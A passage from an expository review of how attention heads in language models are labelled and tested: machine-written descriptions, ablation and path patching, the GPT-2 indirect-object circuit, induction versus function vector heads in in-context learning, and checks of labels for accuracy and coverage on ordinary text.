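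MAPS can be checked against the known name movers in GPT-2 small. It labelled all three as name copiers and both negative name movers as heads that suppress names. It also assigned other relations to each of these five heads. Elsewhere in the model, it found 21 more name copiers, 6 of which were already known as backup name movers. The original label correctly described what these heads do in the sentences about John and Mary, but it made them sound more specialized and rarer than their weights suggest.

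Elhelo and Geva also see support for universality in their results. They compared four of the models on several relations and found that the highest head score was similar across models, despite differences in architecture and training data. The best country-to-capital head scores 0.98 in GPT-2 xl, 0.97 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1 70B.

The models are less similar in the full results. The best country-to-capital head in Llama-3.1 8B scores only 0.49, and the top score for a word's first letter ranges from 0.32 in GPT-2 xl to 0.95 in Llama-3.1 70B. The number of heads with a given label varies even more. GPT-2 xl has 71 name copiers, while Llama-3.1 70B has 14 despite having over four times as many heads. Some of these counts also reflect the architecture. In Llama-3.1, groups of heads share their key and value matrices, and heads in the same group often got the same labels.

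Elhelo and Geva studied only one copy of each model, so their data can't show whether a GPT-2 xl retrained from a different seed would again have 71 name copiers, or 20. The models also differ in size, training data, vocabulary and architecture all at once, which makes it hard to say what caused any other difference between them. A similar top score doesn't show whether the heads compute where to attend in the same way. At most, the results are evidence for the weak form of universality, that these models all store some of the same word associations in their OV circuits.

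### GPT-4o writes the label

A list of relations can only find functions that somebody thought of in advance. Elhelo and Geva therefore also tried working in the other direction, from the head to a description. They first looked for the tokens that a head affects most, using the ratio

`σ = ‖e · W_VO‖ / ‖e‖`

where e is the token's vector and the double bars mean its length. A high ratio means that the head writes a large vector, relative to the input, when it attends to that token. They took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, listed the 5 tokens that each one promotes most according to M, and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern or answer "Unclear". Simply taking the largest entries in M would have favoured tokens with long vectors, and could have filled the list from just a few rows.

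GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 percent of all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers but 20 to 60 percent in the early and last layers. One possible reason is that early heads work with information that doesn't correspond to output words. For instance, a previous-token head is defined by position, so a list of word pairs could not reveal it.

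Some of the descriptions are convincing. Head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade", and GPT-4o described it as extending time periods into longer ones. A head in GPT-2 xl links "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

Five graduate students then judged the output for a random sample of 272 heads. In 80 percent of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87 percent of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. These cases made up about 17 percent of the sampled heads, and roughly a quarter of the heads that GPT-4o described. GPT-4o rarely missed a pattern that the students saw, so its "Unclear" labels are more trustworthy than its descriptions.

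Even the 80 percent agreement is only about whether the descriptions are plausible. The students saw the same 30 lists as GPT-4o, with its description next to them, and judged whether it fitted. A description can do well on that test by summarizing the lists, including anything accidental in them, or by being vague. For head 15.3 in Pythia 6.9B, which promotes years, GPT-4o wrote that the years reflect the "historical significance" of the input. One of the inputs is "lantern", which the head maps to 1870, 1880 and 1930, but almost any year would probably have fitted that description.

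A correct prediction is stronger evidence because it could have turned out wrong. If head 16.11 extends time periods, "minute" should promote "hour", and "century" should promote "millennium". A researcher could write down 50 such pairs before looking, then check them by reading the rows of M or running the model on new text. The relation score is this kind of test when the analyst fixes the pairs first, but GPT-4o's descriptions did not have to pass one.

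### Scoring a description on text

Two studies from 2026 test machine-written descriptions by using them to make predictions. They build on work that began with neurons. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes an earlier method that first found a neuron that predicts a certain token, then found the heads that activate it, and then had explanations written for those heads.

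Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, describe parts of heads. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each with its own strength. For the QK circuit, the attention score before scaling and softmax becomes

`score = Σ_i λ_i (q_i · h_1)(k_i · h_2)`

where h_1 is the residual stream vector of the token that is attending, h_2 is that of the token it might attend to, and λ_i is the strength of part i. A part with a large λ_i adds a lot to the score when h_1 lines up with the direction q_i and h_2 lines up with k_i. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found these directions tend to match the features a head uses, which makes them natural candidates for a description. The same approach works on OV circuits. *From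 Weights to Concepts* (2026) applied it to CLIP, a model that links images with text, and matched one direction in a vision head to "pink red" and "red telephone" without using any images.

For Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues took the three strongest parts of each head's circuits and treated each direction and its opposite as separate features. They had a language model describe each feature from the 16 texts that activated it most, then tested whether the description was enough to pick out 8 activating texts from among 20 random ones. They reported an F1 score, which combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of activating texts found. For example, if 7 of 10 picks are correct, those shares are 0.70 and 0.875, and the F1 score is 0.78. Random guessing scores 0.143.

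Head 25 in layer 11 has a query direction described as words about festivals (score 0.96) and a matching key direction described as months, holidays and seasonal events (score 1.00). In a text about Halloween, the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". When the researchers set the strength of this pair of directions to zero, that attention weakened, as the descriptions imply it should. Another pair in the same head relates to places and abbreviations, so the label "Halloween head" would cover only part of what the head does.

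Cho and colleagues warn against treating a high F1 score as proof that a direction means something. They cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), in which trained and untrained networks often got similar description scores, though for a different kind of feature. The test is also lenient, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about Christmas. The description "festivals" could still score well for a direction that responded only to Christmas. Near misses, such as texts about Easter or birthdays, would be a harder test.

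Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, label each head with a Python program instead of an English sentence. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, writes the program from examples of the head's attention. The program takes a new sentence and returns a full attention pattern. This leaves less room for vagueness than an English description, because the program must output a number for every pair of tokens. They produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

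They score each program on held-out children's stories by how much its predicted attention overlaps with the real attention. They compare the real and predicted weights at each token, then divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a row has real weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and a program puts all its weight on the first token, the smaller weights sum to 0.79 and the larger ones to 1.22, so the overlap is 0.65. A very simple program can therefore score well on any head that attends mostly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues found that such programs fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads.

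Most importantly for labelling, a program written from one head's examples was almost never the best available description of that head, even when it ran as valid code. For 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a program written for another head fitted better. Switching to the best program raised the mean overlap from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.69 and 0.74 for the best programs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Choosing the best program from a large library favours lucky fits, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain as large as TinyLlama's. More likely, many first attempts were poor and a few general programs fit many heads.

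Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the best-fitting heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 percent on average. With 30 to 40 percent replaced, models kept most of their accuracy on question-answering tests. But deleting the same heads preserved accuracy about equally well until roughly half of them were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so up to those points, accuracy on these tests is not evidence that a program works better than no head at all.

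## Testing a label by intervening on the head

A head can fit its label perfectly and still have no effect on the model's predictions. To test for an effect, researchers change the head's output while the model runs and measure how the predictions change. This is better evidence of a causal role than anything in the attention pattern or the weights, but the result depends on what researchers substitute for the head's real output and on how the rest of the model responds.

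### What to put in a head's place

Zero ablation, the simplest method, replaces the head's output with zeros. But the head may never output zero in normal use, and later layers may rely on its average output as a constant. Removing that constant can impair the model in ways unrelated to the label.

Suppose a head adds 6 to some quantity when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. Only the difference between 6 and 4 carries information about the name. On a "Mary" sentence, zero ablation removes all 6. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output, 5, so it removes only 1. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on another randomly chosen text, either 6 or 4, so it removes either nothing or 2. It also removes 1 on average, but half the time the substituted output indicates the wrong name. Resample ablation can therefore reduce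 the model's performance more than zero ablation, although it at least gives later layers a vector that the head really produces.

Mean ablation also depends on which texts go into the average. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied the sentences about John and Mary, where "John" appears twice and the right continuation is "Mary". Every such sentence repeats one name, so an average over them would have preserved information about the repetition. The paper instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, which kept the grammar at each position constant.

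Activation patching replaces a head's output on the original text with its output on another text, usually one that differs in a single respect, and lets the later layers recompute. If the two texts differ only in their names and the patch changes the answer, the head must carry information about the names. In the reverse test, the researcher corrupts the prompt, restores one head's original output, and checks whether the model gives the right answer again.

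If an intervention of this kind worsens the model's predictions on a set of prompts, those predictions depend on something in the head's output, though the label may be wrong about what that is. If the model does as well as before, it can manage without the head, but the head may still have been doing what the label says.

### Isolating one path

A head can affect the logits directly or through later heads, and ordinary patching mixes the two. The Redwood team introduced path patching to separate them. To measure how much a head affects some receiver, such as a later head's query or the final residual stream, the researcher takes four steps:

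1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, and record every head's output.
2. Run the original again, with the chosen head's output taken from the second sentence and every other head frozen at its original output.
3. Record what would reach the receiver in that run.
4. Run the original once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

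Freezing the other heads blocks any effect that travels through them. Effects can still pass through the MLPs, so the measured effect is not strictly "direct."

### The indirect-object circuit

The team built their sentences from 15 templates and scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. The right name can outscore the repeated one without being the model's top prediction, and its average probability was only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports that GPT-2 small reached 79.7 percent accuracy on the paper's own prompts.

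The team worked backward from the logits with path patching and found three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) that strongly raised the logit difference, which it labeled name movers. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction, with a correlation above 0.81. The team also used the weights to compute what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For each of the three, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The attention pattern, the copying and the causal effect all support the label, at least on these prompts.

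Something has to steer the name movers toward "Mary" and away from "John". By patching paths into their queries, the team found four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. The team then patched in outputs from sentences where they had changed the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both. The results roughly fit the formula

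`logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name`

where each signal is 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when it is inverted. Inverting only the name left the model still preferring "Mary", with a measured difference of 1.77. Inverting only the position brought it down to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name is, and only secondarily which name it is. Their attention patterns could not have shown this.

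The position signal comes partly from two induction heads. Both pass the usual test on repeated random tokens, but in this circuit they help mark a position that other heads then attend to less. The label "induction head" is therefore accurate for random text but poorly predicts what these heads do in this circuit.

Early heads in a circuit are also easy to overlook. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far they depart from what token types and word co-occurrence would predict. Name movers rank high, but the duplicate-token heads that feed them, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, rank near last because their attention is predictable. Duplicate-token heads are an essential early step in the Redwood account, so a low rank on this measure doesn't mean a head is unimportant.

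### The heads that take over

The team then ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by just 5 percent, although the model should have failed if no other head could output the name. Path patching on the ablated model showed that backup name movers were outputting the name instead. The team listed eight of them, using an effect-size threshold of 2 percent that they admit was arbitrary.

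Four of the backups closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The negative name movers also became less negative, and head 10.7 started to raise the logit difference it had previously lowered.

The name movers appear important under path patching but almost irrelevant under ablation. Path patching holds the other heads fixed, so it measures what a head contributes in the intact model. Ablation measures what the model loses after the other heads have changed their outputs in response. Both measurements are legitimate, but a paper that calls a head "important" should specify which one supports the claim.

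The team guessed that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes similar compensation outside that task, in Pythia 160M, where the induction scores of some heads dropped sharply while those of others rose. In the 14M model, the changes were small and mostly went in the same direction.

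### Two redundant heads in numbers

Redundancy can make an ablation study misleading even if no head changes its behavior. Suppose two heads both find the right name, and each writes 3 units in its favor. A later layer adds them up but passes on at most 3, so removing either head alone doesn't change what the layer passes on.

| Heads left in place | Units written | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
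| Both | 6 | 3 |
| Only the first | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When two heads can each produce a behavior without the other, ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both destroys the behavior. An analyst who tests heads one at a time would therefore discard both, while one who removes them in sequence would attribute the whole behavior to whichever head was removed second.

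The opposite error is also possible. If the later layer passed on nothing unless both heads were intact, ablating either one would remove the full 3, and the two effects would add up to twice the behavior being explained. Ablating heads in groups addresses both errors, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

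### How complete was the circuit?

The Redwood team tested the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating everything outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. This is weaker support than it seems, because a smaller circuit they tested, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Leaving out known parts of the mechanism improved the result on this measure.

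They therefore added a completeness test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce performance by the same amount. The reductions matched when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets where the reductions differed, they found some for which the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit failed the hardest tests.

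The account did better at predicting a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. The team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passages, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then rated the wrong name more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team concedes that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Even so, the prediction concerned new text and could have failed.

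### Replacing a head with its label

Ablation tests whether a head matters, but it is a weak test of the label. Removing a name mover head would reduce the model's performance by the same amount whatever the head was called. A more demanding test keeps only the activity the label describes, removes the rest, and measures how much of the head's effect remains.

The copy suppression label from McDougall and colleagues is more general than "negative name mover", since it covers any token that has already appeared, not only names. It also fits part of the ablation result. A head that suppresses copying has less to suppress once the main copying heads are removed, so its negative effect should shrink. It is harder to see from the label alone why head 10.7 ends up helping the correct name. An explanation of the head has to account for that too, and measuring how much of the head's effect the label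 reproduces would show how much remains unexplained.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, applies this idea to a whole explanation. Wherever the explanation implies that two texts should give interchangeable activations, researchers replace one text's activation with the other's. If the model's predictions get worse, the explanation is incomplete.

In the comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Redwood ran a similar but simpler test, using idealised attention rules for two-layer models. The best of those rules left about a quarter of the induction head's measured effect unexplained. The comment also reports that the head's OV circuit did some fuzzy matching of words with similar meanings, which the standard account of literal copying leaves out. The label described most of what the head did, but this was in a very small model, where the mechanism should be at its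 cleanest.

### Do induction heads produce in-context learning?

The biggest dispute about the causal role of a labelled head concerns in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning using loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Their score is the difference in average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A bigger difference means that the text in between improves the model's predictions more.

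"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 new and existing models with up to 13 billion parameters, each trained once. Its in-context learning score measures how much lower a model's loss is late in a text than early on, in nats (natural-log units). In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, using a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer model showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

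The coincidence across so many models is impressive, but a third factor could explain it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to compose heads in different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each of the larger models, so two changes could look simultaneous when they were not.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests whether induction causes the jump in in-context learning by changing the model's architecture. The change blends each token's key with the previous token's key, which lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, but a large model could still rely on something else.

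Their most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, at many points in training. In small models without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, partly because the computation required grows faster than model size. They were also more cautious about small models with MLPs, where a mechanism may use two heads but work reasonably well with one, like the redundant pair above.

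For large models, the case that induction heads drive in-context learning rested on analogy and examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the induction test on random tokens and also matched abstract categories. Given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", it put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one. This example makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to more than literal copying, but it doesn't establish how much of the model's in-context learning they explain.

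By this score, ablating most of the other heads also appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more room for context to improve it. The score settled at about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models were much better at predicting text, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. A score that is about the same for all these models probably misses much of what people mean when they say that a large model learns from examples.

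### Removing induction heads from larger models

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether this ability depends on induction heads in two larger models. They gave every head a prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, then mean-ablated the top 1 percent or 3 percent, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

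The artificial tasks used meaningless labels. In the repetition task, for example, "X H X H" gets the label "Foo" and "Z E W F" gets "Bar". Other tasks used word pairs, such as a fruit and an animal versus a piece of furniture and a profession. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
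| Repetition, 10 examples, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repetition, 10 examples, InternLM | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples, InternLM | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples, Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples, InternLM | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

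Removing 31 heads brought Llama's accuracy on the repetition task close to chance, which is 50 percent. Removing 31 random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy, but far less.

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was telling subjective sentences from objective ones, ablating the top 1 percent of heads in Llama removed 63.8 percent of this benefit, while ablating random heads removed 11.8 percent. On sentiment classification, the targeted ablation removed 113 percent, so the model was slightly less accurate with the examples than it was with none. Among the exceptions was a hate speech dataset, on which the targeted ablation did no more damage in Llama than the random one.

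They also tried a finer intervention, attention knockout, on the artificial tasks. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. Doing this to the top 1 percent of heads in Llama cut accuracy on repetition to 65.3 percent, nearly as low as the 59.7 percent from removing the heads. This is the study's best evidence that the induction pattern itself matters, rather than something else these heads do.

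In InternLM, blocking the pattern reduced accuracy on repetition more than removing the heads did. With 3 percent of heads affected, accuracy fell to 61.2 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for full ablation. One likely reason is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that can't attend to its usual target attends to something else. Blocking the pattern would then add misleading information as well as remove the head's function.

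The weak point is that Crosbie and Shutova chose the heads by prefix matching alone, which they acknowledge is a proxy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that a similar probe, which does not measure the head's output, was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction. A head can also score well on prefix matching and perform a different function on real prompts. Random controls do not rule out that possibility, even strict ones like those in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which exclude any head ranked in the top 300 for induction.

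### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that this happened in earlier studies. They compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

To find function vector heads, they first took prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and averaged each head's output over them. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. A head's score is how much the probability of the right answer rises when its average output from the good prompts replaces its output on the shuffled one:

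`score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head restored) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)`

If restoring a head raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, it scores 0.15.

The top 2 percent of heads by function vector score barely overlapped with the top 2 percent by induction score. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had 5 to 15 percent. But in most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. An experiment that ablates many "induction heads" is therefore likely to remove some function vector heads too.

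Yin and Steinhardt first ablated induction heads and function vector heads without correcting for the overlap between them. Removing either kind hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads hurt it most. They then repeated the test, sparing the top 2 percent of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads now did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

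In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the difference grew with model size. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong forms of universality, since the same kinds of head matter to different degrees at different sizes. Function vector scores showed no clear trend with size, so larger models didn't simply have stronger function vector heads.

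The ranking reversed on the loss measure used by Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the score more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute therefore comes from two groups using the same name for different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling Olsson and colleagues' measure the "token-loss difference".

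Their case against induction heads is good, but the comparison is not quite even. They selected function vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot prompts and induction heads for their attention on random tokens, so it is less surprising that function vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. They scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, which guards against heads that suit only the scoring tasks. But function vector heads still have the advantage of being selected for the kind of effect that the ablations measure.

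Because the exclusion rule leaves out the leading function vector heads, it also prevents the test from showing how much of the effect of a head with both properties comes from its induction behavior. Yin and Steinhardt also didn't test the two models that Crosbie and Shutova used. Tasks with labels like "Foo" and "Bar" may depend more on finding and copying an earlier label than naming opposites does. If so, both studies' findings could be correct for their own tasks.

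### Heads that change function during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

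Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, function vector heads may be polysemantic, combining induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as they take on more functions. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still makes the model perform worse. But their preferred explanation doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

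Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads formed. Induction heads could therefore have been necessary for learning the few-shot ability, even if the finished model can work without them. Ablating heads at the end of training can't test this. The test would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form, which Yin and Steinhardt propose as future work.

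### The same split in newer models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. They trained all three on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, but built the layers differently. The first was a standard 36-layer model. The second began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of its own layers. The third ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass.

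All three showed the pattern that Yin and Steinhardt had reported. Ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference.

Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain the split. When they ablated 9 percent of heads, the harm from losing function vector heads appeared early and then largely levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing through the text. The token-loss difference, which subtracts late loss from early loss, mostly misses damage that levels off early. If an ablation adds 0.1 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference doesn't change, although the model has become worse at both positions. In the standard model, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads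 for predicting later tokens, contrary to what the token-loss difference implied.

The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens. In the grown model, ten of the twelve heads with the highest induction scores descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. All three models were trained on the same text and had heads that fit the label "induction head", but how much they depended on those heads varied with how their layers were built.

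## Checking a label on ordinary text

A label can fit a head's attention, its weights and its effect on the model's answers, but only on the prompts the researcher chose. Those prompts, such as blocks of repeated random tokens or sentences about John and Mary, often bear little resemblance to training text. A head named for what it does on these prompts may have a broader function that includes the task, or several unrelated functions, only one of which the prompts trigger. Cho and colleagues criticize naming heads after the tasks used to find them, because heads can be polysemantic.

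Labels don't always carry over from one analysis to another, even within GPT-2 small. The Redwood team listed three previous-token heads and four induction heads in its circuit for the John and Mary sentences. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored the model's heads again and kept the ten highest for each label. Those lists include all three previous-token heads but only two of the four induction heads. The other two may still do some induction, since ten is an arbitrary cutoff.

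### One neuron, three meanings

Early evidence of this problem came from neurons, the individual entries in a model's vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they took from BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described someone pulling an object out of a coat or a briefcase. An analyst with only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

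Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14 percent of sets drawn at random. But across four datasets they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions in the same space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was not evidence that the neuron was special.

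Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space. Nearby sentences in that space also tend to be similar, so the ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction will have something in common. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. In each dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9 percent of pairs did so in all four datasets, but chance would produce about 1.7 percent in a single dataset and almost none in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. The same advice applies to an attention head labeled from its strongest examples.

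### Accuracy and coverage

A fair test of a label on ordinary text has four steps:

1. Write the label as a rule that predicts where the head attends, and preferably what it writes, then leave the wording alone.
2. Draw fresh text from several kinds of source.
3. Find the places where the rule makes a prediction, and count how many predictions hold.
4. Collect the head's strong attention links wherever they occur, and count how many the rule accounts for.

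Step 3 measures the label's accuracy and step 4 measures its coverage. Suppose a head has the label "attends from a closing quotation mark to the opening one". A researcher finds 200 closing quotation marks in fresh text, and in 190 cases the head's largest weight falls on the opening mark, so the accuracy is 95 percent. The researcher then takes 1,000 of the head's links with a weight above 0.5, leaving out links to attention sinks. Only 300 of them run from a closing quotation mark to an opening one, so the coverage is 30 percent.

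The label is reliable where it applies, but it leaves out 700 of the head's strong links, or 70 percent. If those links run from closing brackets to opening brackets, the label is too narrow, and "matches paired punctuation" would be better. If they run from surnames to first names, the head is polysemantic and needs a second label. The two numbers are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the leftover links to tell which one applies.

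If the examples are independent, the sampling error is roughly 3 percentage points either way for both figures. Links from the same document often aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The figures also depend on the threshold of 0.5, which the researcher should set before looking at the results. The overlap score that Hayes and colleagues use for their machine-written programs combines both kinds of failure, so a low score doesn't show which one occurred.

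### A label that covers three-quarters of a head's effect

McDougall and colleagues came close to measuring both quantities for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which the Redwood team had called a negative name mover. They relabeled it a copy suppression head. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

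The label was tested on OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data. In 78 percent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. This figure measures how accurately the label describes what the head writes.

To measure coverage, they deleted everything from the head's output except what the label describes, and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is 0 when they are identical:

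`effect explained = 1 − D(only the labelled part kept) / D(head's direct effect removed)`

If removing the head's direct effect gave an average divergence of 0.100, and keeping only the labelled part gave 0.023, the label would explain 77 percent of the effect. The measured share was 76.9 percent overall and 88.1 percent on the 1 percent of predictions where the head mattered most.

This figure somewhat overstates how well the label alone predicts the head's output. The test uses the head's real attention weights on the tokens it keeps, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses copying. Still, few labels have any such figure. McDougall and colleagues also found that the two negative heads account for 39 percent of the model's recovery after the name movers are ablated, almost entirely through copy suppression.

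### Three behaviors in one head

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool, to show how a head behaves across a broad sample of text. One of their cases is a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had labelled it a line-width head, because it helps the model count the characters since the last line break. Its strongest examples showed three behaviors:

- It attends from a line break to the previous line break, as the label implies.
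- It attends from the end of a year to its beginning. The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

Few examples fell outside these three groups. Luger and colleagues also plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, and in each plot the three behaviors formed separate clusters. They treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses, because a visible difference may not affect the attention score. But the clusters and the examples together made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

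When Luger and colleagues tested every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the example texts nor the tracing of features had revealed. The obvious rule, "years from 1000 to 1999", would hold for 987 of the 1,000 numbers, or 98.7 percent. But the rule fails for 1987 to 1999, which are common in modern writing, so its accuracy on ordinary text could be a good deal lower.

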